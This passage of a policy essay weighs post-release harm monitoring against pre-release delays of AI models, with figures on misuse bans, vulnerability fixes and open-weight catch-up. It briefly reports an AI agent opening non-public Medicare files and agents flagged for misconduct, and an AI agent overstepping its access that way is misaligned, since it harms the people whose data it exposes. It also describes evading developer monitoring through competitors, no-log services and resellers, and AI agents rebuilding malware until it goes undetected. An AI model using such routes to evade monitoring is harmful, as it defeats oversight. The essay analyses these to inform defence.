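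The study is still evidence that outsiders usually find the AI failures the public hears about. That favors protecting whistleblowers and giving independent researchers access over relying on companies to report their own failures. But the study doesn't measure how long it took to find the failures, so it can't show whether the warnings came in time.

Many organizations may not be looking for failures at all. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organizations, and 9% of small companies, actively monitored their AI systems in use. Medicine has a long tradition of monitoring drugs, but Williams and Scurrell cite research finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

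### What a developer can see

Companies that host their own models have much better data than journalists do, because they can see attempts at misuse before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Inder Gopal, a research professor at the Indian Institute of Science, counts 38 case studies in it. They range from fake dating apps to espionage.

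Some of these cases contain information that a test before release could hardly have provided. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. When a product detected a program, the agents rebuilt it until it went unnoticed. A capability evaluation might show that a model can rewrite malware, but not that spies had already organized their work this way, or that defenders could no longer expect a new detection rule to slow the spies for long.

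Monitoring can also reveal preparations for an attack. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The best answer that supporters of monitoring have to the problem of rare events is that people who plan a catastrophe may leave traces while they prepare, so monitors don't have to wait for one to happen.

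But the group had also built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude, so Anthropic could no longer see all of its work. Several other cases in the report have similar gaps.

| What the developer can't see | Case | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that go to another company's model | A platform for virologists sent the requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor | The competitor |
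| Content that nobody stores | The same platform reached Claude through a service that kept no data | Automated filters, but only as each request arrives |
| The people behind an account | One account served more than a dozen unrelated customers | The reseller that ran the account |
| Models on the user's own computers | A Chinese military researcher used a self-hosted model alongside Claude | Possibly nobody outside the user's organization |

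Anthropic noticed the platform for virologists in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and the authorities, but the operator was back within days.

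Even when a company can read the requests, it may not understand their purpose. The chikungunya work was planned for a military research institute, but similar research can help develop vaccines. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, did not know whether the research was meant for weapons. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, but most were ordinary civilian science, so flagging all of them would have raised mostly false alarms.

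Banning an account doesn't necessarily stop the harm. Anthropic found that a consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. According to The Next Web, the finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after the ban. Anthropic learned of the harm only after it had begun, and could do little to stop it.

Developers also create some of their own blind spots. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting intended for internal use switched off both the biological weapons filters and logging from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap affected about 50,000 people whom outside vendors had hired to give feedback on Anthropic's models, and who exchanged some 133 million messages with them. The article gives no sign that anyone exploited the gap, but without logs, exploitation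 would be hard to detect.

All of this makes misuse reports a poor basis for statistics. Anthropic says that its case studies are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It has also analyzed a larger group, the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But the number of bans depends on how much misuse a company detects, as well as how much occurs. If a company catches 80% of 1,000 abusive accounts one year and 40% of 2,000 the next, it bans 800 both times, although the number of abusive accounts has doubled. The number of accounts also doesn't show how many people are involved. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its own customers' requests to Claude.

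A stricter developer may make its figures look better by driving criminals elsewhere. The most determined could move to open-weight models, whose use Anthropic considers very difficult to monitor. Bans could then fall at every major company while total misuse rises.

### An 84-day delay

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice on September 10, 84 days later.

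Within these 84 days, OpenAI gave its first public warning about GPT-6 Astra and, 27 days later, released the model. AISI estimated in February that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by about 50% in 84 days. By the time the government could respond to what one agent had done, it might have had to defend its systems against considerably more capable agents.

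EU data protection law gives organizations 72 hours to notify the authorities of a personal data breach. The delay in the Medicare case was 28 times as long. The EU rule doesn't generally apply to an Australian agency's files, and the 72 hours start only when the organization becomes aware of the breach, but the rule shows how quickly regulators think breaches should be reported.

The two dates alone don't show what caused the delay. Somebody had to notice the access, recognize that it was unauthorized, decide to report it and find the right person to tell. Better automatic monitoring would help most if noticing took 80 days, but a reporting deadline would do more if OpenAI noticed within a week. Incident reports should include the date of each step so that investigators can tell which remedy to recommend.

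One case also doesn't show how long the delay usually is. AISI's security monitoring flagged misconduct by AISI's own agents after about three days, but the public didn't learn of Anthropic's earliest breach until more than three months after it happened.

How much a delay matters depends on the harm. In the fraud example, a model that adds $100 million a year in losses would cause about $23 million in losses over 84 days. That is serious, but a warning at that point would leave time to prevent most of the remaining losses. An attacker can copy a file in a few minutes, and a later warning can't make it secret again. A contagious virus would be worse still, because the number of people infected could double many times before the warning came.

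### Harms that develop slowly

Monitoring works best for harms that build up over months. A test before release can check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a lonely teenager in one conversation, but it can't easily show whether the teenager will stop seeing friends after talking to the chatbot every evening for a year.

Williams and Scurrell cite a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. They calculate that about a fifth of those users spent at least as much time with AI as with friends. They also describe a 14-year-old who had used such a companion and died by suicide in February 2024. The allegations in such cases are that the companions encouraged dependence and discouraged young people from seeking help.

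Three proposed measures of dependence in use are how long people take to end a conversation, how often they return, and how much of their social contact is with AI instead of people. A company could collect the first two from its own records, but for the third it would have to ask users, or researchers would have to follow them over time.

Loss of skill could be another slow harm. A junior lawyer who lets a model draft every contract may never learn to notice a missing clause, and would then be unable to check the model's work. Williams and Scurrell present this as a hypothesis. Research shows that adults hand mental work over to machines, but nobody has systematically documented the effect on people still learning the skill. A law firm could test it by asking junior staff to draft some contracts without AI every few months and comparing their progress with that of earlier recruits.

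Systems can also get worse because the world changes around them. TRENDS Research & Advisory gives the example of a program that predicts whether people will repay loans. If its developer trained it on financial behavior from before the COVID-19 pandemic, it might misjudge borrowers afterward, and a test in 2019 could not have used data from 2021 to check for this.

Williams and Scurrell go further and argue that fixed tests before release can't detect such harms even in principle. That is true of question-and-answer tests, but developers could also run longer trials. The laboratory study of beginners in biology lasted eight weeks, and a developer could give volunteers a companion chatbot for as long and measure their loneliness before and after. Such a trial might detect dependence that develops quickly, but it would miss effects that take years or that appear only when most of a teenager's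 classmates use the same product.

Slow harms leave more time to respond than a cyberattack does. If dependence takes a year to develop and researchers can detect it after three months, a company can change its product before most users suffer the full effect. Showing that the product caused the dependence is harder than detecting it.

### Why a car crash is easier to trace

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They say one important difference is how easily people can trace a harm to the product. This is relatively straightforward when a self-driving car hits someone, and the company's reputation suffers at once, but it is extremely hard with social media.

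A car crash happens at a known time and place, so investigators can examine the wreck, read the car's records and reproduce the faulty braking on a test track. Few other causes of the injuries are plausible, because the victim was healthy a minute earlier. Depression develops gradually and has many possible causes. It is hard to trace to a social network because every user sees different posts, the company keeps changing how it selects them, and nearly everyone of the same age uses something similar, which leaves few non-users for comparison.

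When a product makes a common condition slightly more common, the harm is hard to detect from individual cases. Williams and Scurrell cite research in which each daily hour of social media was associated with 13% higher odds of depression among adolescents. If 150 of every 1,000 teenagers would be depressed anyway, 13% higher odds would raise the number to about 166. A doctor who saw all 166 could not tell which 16 were the additional cases. Social media may not even have caused those 16, because teenagers who are already depressed may spend more time online. If a car injured 16 people in 1,000, its maker would face an investigation long before anyone needed statistics, because the injuries would be easier to trace to the car.

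Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people have had more than a century to develop safety standards for transportation, and that people did not hold car manufacturers responsible for safety in the early decades. How easily harm can be attributed therefore depends partly on what societies set up to trace it, such as crash investigators, registration plates and data recorders.

AI products vary in the same way. A robot that injures a worker resembles a car, and a chatbot that makes people lonelier resembles social media. Cyberattacks fall in between, since a company may know when someone broke in but not whether a model helped, or which one. Automated decisions can be even harder to trace. People refused a loan often can't know that an AI system took part in the decision, as TRENDS Research & Advisory notes, so they can't report a failure.

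Some of the data on harm could be improved fairly cheaply. Developers could keep records of what their agents do, and lenders could tell applicants when they use AI. To detect harms that develop slowly, a company could give a new feature to randomly chosen users first and compare them with other users after six months. Choosing users at random would separate the effect of the feature from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. The company would have to do this before everyone has the feature.

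### What would make monitoring good enough

People who want harm monitoring to be the main warning would first have to show how much it misses. Outside testers could measure this by staging, for example, 100 attempts at misuse, some directly and some through resellers or several companies' models, without telling the companies' monitoring teams when to expect them. If the teams detected 60, analysts could adjust their counts of real misuse for the 40% they missed. These drills can't cover open-weight models on private computers, so monitoring would also need data from the places where attacks arrive, such as banks, hospitals and companies that make DNA to order.

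As with the misread hospital scans, analysts would also need to know how often people used the system. To interpret a rise in incidents, they would need some measure of how much effort went into finding them.

Monitoring must also be fast enough to leave time for a response. Suppose a new kind of attack takes 60 days to spread from its inventors to ordinary criminals. If monitors need 10 days to notice it, companies 15 to report it and software makers 30 to repair the flaw, defenders finish with five days to spare. If notice of the attack alone takes 84 days, the attack will have spread to ordinary criminals before the repair begins. A monitoring system should therefore publish how long each step takes, and somebody should have the authority to restrict a model when the data justify it.

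Harm data can warn of a rare disaster only if enough smaller incidents come first. Suppose each serious incident has a one in ten chance of becoming a catastrophe, and governments act only after three smaller ones. The chance that the first three all stay small is 0.9³, or 73%, so 27% of the time the catastrophe comes before the response. If the chance per incident is one in 100, the 27% falls to 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous faults to appear while little is at stake, which implies that the real chance per incident is closer to one in 100. The incidents of 2026 all stayed small, which is encouraging, but there were too few to show whether that is right.

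Monitoring could plausibly meet these conditions for fraud and many cyberattacks within a few years, because attempts are frequent and victims usually find out. It could meet them for dependence on chatbots if companies allowed proper comparisons. Engineered pandemics are too rare to provide a track record, so supporters of monitoring would have to rely on drills and on ambiguous cases like the blocked grant application.

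## What delaying a release buys and what it costs

When a test or an incident reveals a danger, a developer can delay releasing its next model. During the delay, attackers can't use the model, but neither can the programmers, scientists and security staff who would have used it well. The delay is worth this loss only if people use the time to prevent harm that would otherwise have followed the release.

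Supporters of pre-release gates think delaying a release by a few months can prevent a great deal of harm, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the advantage gained from a delay is too short-lived for governments to rely on. The best evidence so far comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders in April 2026 instead of selling it to the public.

### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

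Anthropic called the program Project Glasswing. According to its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic let eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use the model to look for flaws in their systems. It gave the same access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

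The model had already found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A flaw in the video software FFmpeg had survived for 16 years in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic announced the program.

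By May 22, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The update does not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

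Some of the 10,000 may also be less serious than they first appeared. Anthropic separately used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91% were real, but only 62% were high or critical.

More is known about repairs to open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) shared the May figures with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

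| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known fixes | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed hundreds of flaws, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported new ones much faster. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can move faster when they own the code. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

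The length of the delay depends on how the model is used. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 63 days after announcing Glasswing. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the public version passes cybersecurity questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. Most users therefore waited two months for this class of model, while its hacking abilities remained limited to approved users. On October 6, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals.

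A hospital outside Project Glasswing could not use the new model to check its own network, even after June 9. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organizations would join, including some in healthcare, water and power. The program had reached about 200 organizations at that point, and Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

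### A delay is worth what defenders do with it

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a new model can find a large set of flaws, and defenders with early access fix half of the remaining flaws every 60 days. After *t* days, they have fixed 1 − 0.5^(t/60) of the flaws. The last column is for slower defenders, who need 240 days to fix half.

| Delay | Flaws fixed if half take 60 days | Flaws fixed if half take 240 days |
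|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29% | 8% |
| 60 days | 50% | 16% |
| 120 days | 75% | 29% |
| 180 days | 88% | 41% |

The slower defenders need 120 days to do what the faster ones do in 30. If defenders fix nothing, even a long delay only postpones the attacks.

Each additional month of delay also prevents less damage than the one before. Suppose an immediate release would cause $400 million of damage, the damage falls in proportion to the flaws fixed, and every 30 days of delay costs honest users $60 million. With the faster defenders, the first 30 days prevent $117 million of damage and the next 30 prevent $83 million, so both are worthwhile. A third month would prevent only $59 million, slightly less than it costs. With the slower defenders, even the first month prevents only $33 million, so the developer should either release the model now or find a way to speed up the repairs.

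Open-source maintainers seem to fix flaws at a pace closer to that of the slower defenders. In the 164 days between May 22 and November 2, Anthropic learned of 532 more fixes. Even if all of them were for the 1,499 flaws still open in May, maintainers fixed only about 35% of those flaws, compared with the 85% they would have fixed at the faster pace.

This comparison is rough. Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them, and it sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, so some of the reported flaws may not exist. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company removed duplicates before publishing the November totals. The figures also don't show whether people have installed the fixes, which protect them only once installed.

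If maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first, a short delay could prevent more damage than the percentage of flaws fixed suggests. But an attacker may need only one open flaw to get into a network, so fixing three quarters of the flaws might not prevent three quarters of the break-ins.

### How soon other models catch up

A developer can delay its own model but can't stop others from building one with the same abilities. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, attackers can use that instead, so withholding the original mostly affects honest users.

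Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That average covers many abilities, and the lag can differ by task. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag for cybersecurity alone at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models from February on short tasks, and about as well as a model from the previous November on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it had fewer multi-step tests.

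In the invented example, a lag of four months would let the faster defenders fix 75% of the flaws and the slower ones 29%. A lag of seven months would raise those figures to 91% and 45%. Whether a delay is useful therefore depends more on how fast defenders fix flaws than on where the true lag falls within AISI's range.

Open-weight models could take longer to catch up with Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether they will soon match the sudden improvement from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it the best open-weight model yet at offensive cyber tasks, but still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months.

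In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments can keep track of who builds the most capable models at any given time, because those models require enormous computing clusters. But a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a beginner attack a power grid, gets cheaper to build every year, so a ban on it would have to cover more and more people, eventually including anyone with a good gaming computer.

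Prices support her point. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. These were the easier tasks. DeepSeek's model did worse on the long simulated attacks, but many criminals need only the easier skills.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can hold back the newest abilities for a limited time, and researchers can get better at predicting dangerous abilities so that defenders start earlier. Capability evaluations help with prediction even if the developer never delays a release. Keeping a model private may also slow competitors, because they can't train models on its answers.

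She doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, or several new threats could arrive at once. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that society could adapt to machines more capable than humans, because it has a lot of experience adapting to new weapons and tools but none adapting to such machines.

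Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, made a similar argument earlier. They divide responses into those that change which abilities exist or who has them, and those that reduce the harm from abilities that have already spread. The second group, which they call adaptation, can work at three points. In a phishing attack aimed at an arms manufacturer, the company could:

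- make the attack harder to attempt, by keeping its employees' contact details private;
- stop the attempt from succeeding, by letting very few employees open sensitive files;
- limit the consequences of a theft, by keeping some false documents among the real ones.

Bernardi and colleagues want both kinds of response. They expect restrictions on models to become less practical as more developers can afford to build them. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

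### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A delay lets defenders use a new tool before attackers do. How much that matters depends on the offense-defense balance, since a tool that helps both sides can still make society safer if defenders gain more from it.

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs into software to see what makes it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly a defensive tool because defenders could examine their own systems more closely and paid for much of the development. Narayanan and Kapoor asked why society should restrict language models more tightly when it has already adjusted to tools so far beyond human ability.

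Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier adjustments were painful. When self-spreading attack programs first appeared on the internet, attackers briefly had a huge advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be in real danger during the change to AI. Their precedent therefore supports optimism about the eventual balance between attackers and defenders, but a delay is meant to reduce the damage before that balance is reached.

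Unlike a fuzzer, a language model can also write a working attack on the flaw it finds. Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reported in October that this work used to take an experienced professional weeks or months, and that models can do it in hours. Defenders used to have those weeks or months to test and install a fix.

Government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline that month after researchers discovered weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Some operators shut their sites because they didn't think they could install the fix before they were attacked. Yet one threat researcher said on the second day that the criminals he tracked seemed to have no working attack. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had heard anecdotal evidence of break-ins. He expects about two years of alarming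 weeks, followed by safer software.

The seven experts Reuters interviewed disagreed about how much attackers would gain. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used program curl, said AI tends to find exotic flaws that are hard to exploit. If he is right, counts of newly found flaws overstate both the danger of releasing a model and the benefit of delaying it.

Repairs can cause damage too. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) describes a series of American outages in November that affected flights, email and a large bank. Officials publicly tied only one of them to AI. An internal NSA communications system failed while the agency was fixing a flaw that researchers had found with a lot of help from AI. Defenders who rush to fix flaws during a delay will probably cause more such outages. A longer delay would give them time to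 test each fix before installing it.

### The dispute over extraordinary intervention

Anthropic chose to delay Mythos Preview. A government forcing a company to delay a release is harder to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed forced delays in their May 2026 essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson.

By their account, Thompson accepts that AI is affecting jobs and economic growth as slowly as they predicted. But he thinks its risks are different from those of earlier technologies, because models develop abilities that even their developers don't foresee. He concludes that governments need "extraordinary" rules, including some that prevent companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor found his proposals vague, so they set out three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

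- it restricts an activity because of expected harm instead of demonstrated harm, especially when a less restrictive remedy exists;
- it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse;
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention with one of these marks can still be reasonable, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. The table shows how the marks apply to three events from 2026.

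| Event | Based on expected harm | Restricts people not responsible | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic chose to | No; the government did not order it |
| Federal review under Executive Order 14409 | Yes | Only if the developer agrees | Partly, since the president acted by order |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Apparently | Yes | Largely |

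The export controls came closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor feared. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived by letter on June 12, three days after Fable 5's release. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the two models and gave no details of the security concern. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 about two weeks later.

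The two-week delay may have prevented serious harm, but the public can't check whether it did. A published threshold with a fixed maximum delay would have been less extraordinary, even if it had kept the model off the market just as long.

Narayanan and Kapoor most strongly criticize nonproliferation, the effort to limit how many people or countries obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has been partly enforceable because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are public and other countries can catch up within months.

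They also think nonproliferation is fragile because it depends on a single barrier. Suppose that barrier stops 90% of attacks, while a resilient society has four weaker barriers that each independently stop half. Together, the four stop 94%. If the single barrier fails, every attack gets through, but if one of the four fails, the other three still stop 88%. Assuming the four are independent favors resilience, however, because a very capable model might help an attacker get past several at once.

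People who warn against delaying releases cite encryption as their main historical example. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and investigated a programmer for publishing his code. Courts and later administrations reversed most of this, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. Strict limits at the start could have done society far more harm than they prevented.

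The encryption precedent shows that governments can misjudge a useful technology, but encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds flaws is equally suited to attack and defense. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a case in which society accepted more government power, when terrorists' use of dynamite led to a large expansion of FBI surveillance.

They don't oppose every delay. They put voluntary testing before release fairly low on their scale, and say it could shift the offense-defense balance toward defenders by giving them more time to prepare. Toner also supports short delays, and she finds that many people who call for nonproliferation want little more than a short delay. Much of the remaining disagreement concerns how long a delay should last and who can impose it.

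Narayanan and Kapoor ask how far supporters of restrictions would go if a few months' delay is not enough, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict where AI researchers can travel. A rule could partly address this by ending each delay on a fixed date, or when an open-weight model matches the delayed model's score. A government that refused such a limit would be pursuing nonproliferation.

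### Whether other defenses will be ready

Resilience can replace a delay only if someone builds it, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done little so far. Building it requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. They call such restrictions "morally satisfying" because most of the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

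Events since their essay give little reason for optimism. Mother Jones reports that in the spring the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the main federal cybersecurity agency's programs, and that the agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since the administration took office. As of November, Congress had not settled the agency's budget.

An imperfect gate may be better than a resilience program that nobody funds, which is a serious problem for the case against gates. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neglecting resilience will eventually force governments into harsher and less effective measures. That may be true, but it is also a reason to keep the gate until the other defenses exist.

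A delay that is useful for cybersecurity could be far too short for biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a new vaccine or antiviral drug needs laboratory work, human trials and factories. Toner's suggestions for biological defense include stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Four months might be enough to stockpile some masks, but not to develop a new class of drug.

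Screening DNA orders is one of the faster measures. Laboratories can buy DNA made to order, and someone trying to build a virus might do the same. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and check who the customer is before filling a suspicious order. This works whether the customer got the idea from a model, a textbook or a colleague. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening because it needs no restrictions on AI, and Toner lists it as one way to use an adaptation buffer.

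How well screening works depends on how many suppliers take part. Suppose 90 of 100 suppliers screen their orders and recognize 95% of dangerous sequences. They would have about an 86% chance of catching an attacker who chose a supplier at random, but no chance of catching one who found out which ten don't screen and ordered from one of them. A law requiring those ten to screen would help against the second attacker, unlike better software at the other 90, and a government might be able to pass and enforce one during a delay.

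Attackers could also split a sequence among several suppliers or make DNA with their own machine. A model that can design a new organism might produce a dangerous sequence that doesn't closely resemble anything on the list, so screening is probably more reliable against someone copying a known virus than against someone making a new one.

### The cost of a wrong alarm

Any test will sometimes flag a safe model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

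| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged models, or 14%, are dangerous. Most alarms are false, even though the test looks accurate, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones.

Delaying all 114 models can still be worthwhile if defenders fix flaws quickly enough. Suppose each delay lasts 120 days and costs $50 million, for a total of $5.7 billion, and each of the 16 dangerous models would cause $1 billion of damage if released immediately. If defenders fix 75% of the flaws during the delay, the delays prevent 16 × 0.75 × $1 billion = $12 billion of damage. If slower defenders fix only 29%, the delays prevent about $4.7 billion of damage, which is less than they cost.

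The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of models are dangerous. If the share is 0.2%, fewer than 2% of flagged models are dangerous, and delaying all the flagged models costs about $5.1 billion and prevents $1.2 billion of damage, even with the faster defenders. If the share is 20%, two thirds of flagged models are dangerous, and the delays cost $12 billion and prevent $120 billion of damage.

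Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can reliably estimate this share for catastrophes, because there are no past catastrophes to count. The other inputs are easier, since testers can measure how often a test detects an ability, and economists can estimate what a delay costs.

Policymakers could instead calculate the minimum share at which delays are worthwhile. With the faster defenders and the costs above, it is about 0.9%. People who can't agree on the exact share might still agree on whether it is above or below that.

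A track record is less useful for judging the risk of the worst disasters. If a dangerous model would cause $100 billion of damage instead of $1 billion, delaying releases is worthwhile even if only one model in 12,000 is dangerous. No track record could show whether dangerous models are more or less common than that. Supporters of gates conclude that caution costs little compared with the possible loss. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction if someone imagines a large enough disaster.

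Both sides should want fewer false alarms. If testers gave the 114 flagged models a second, independent test with the same accuracy, it would flag about 13 dangerous models and 10 safe ones, so more than half of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the two tests together would miss 7 of the 20 dangerous models, while the first test alone would miss 4.

Limiting a release instead of banning it also reduces the harm from a false alarm. If Mythos Preview had been much less dangerous than Anthropic thought, its partners would still have used it to fix real flaws, and most other users would have lost about two months of access. A complete ban would have denied the partners access too and left those flaws in place.

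### Evidence that would settle the point

Project Glasswing has shown that early access helps defenders find flaws, but not how many attacks it prevented, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with the model. The next time Anthropic restricts a model, it could learn more by randomly choosing which qualified organizations get access first, since more will qualify than it can admit at once. Researchers could then compare how quickly the early and late groups install fixes, and how often attackers break in.

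Such a comparison would be useful only if developers published how many flaws the early group had fixed, with the fixes installed, by the release date and by the day an open-weight model reached the same score on the same tests. They would also have to estimate how much the delay harmed the people who waited, including defenders outside the program.

If the early group had clearly fewer break-ins, and finished most repairs before an equally capable open-weight model appeared, the case for delays of a few months would be strong. If both groups were still working through the same backlog when that model arrived, the money would be better spent on maintainers and on help for hospitals and schools, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A longer delay would make sense only if repairs were continuing at a good pace and other models were still far behind.

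Biology would need different measurements, because there are too few attacks to count. Authorized testers could place disguised orders for harmless fragments of dangerous sequences with every DNA supplier, report which suppliers filled them, and repeat the test every few months. The results would show how long suppliers take to close gaps in their screening. If that takes two years and open-weight models catch up in four months, a delay alone would leave most of that period unprotected.
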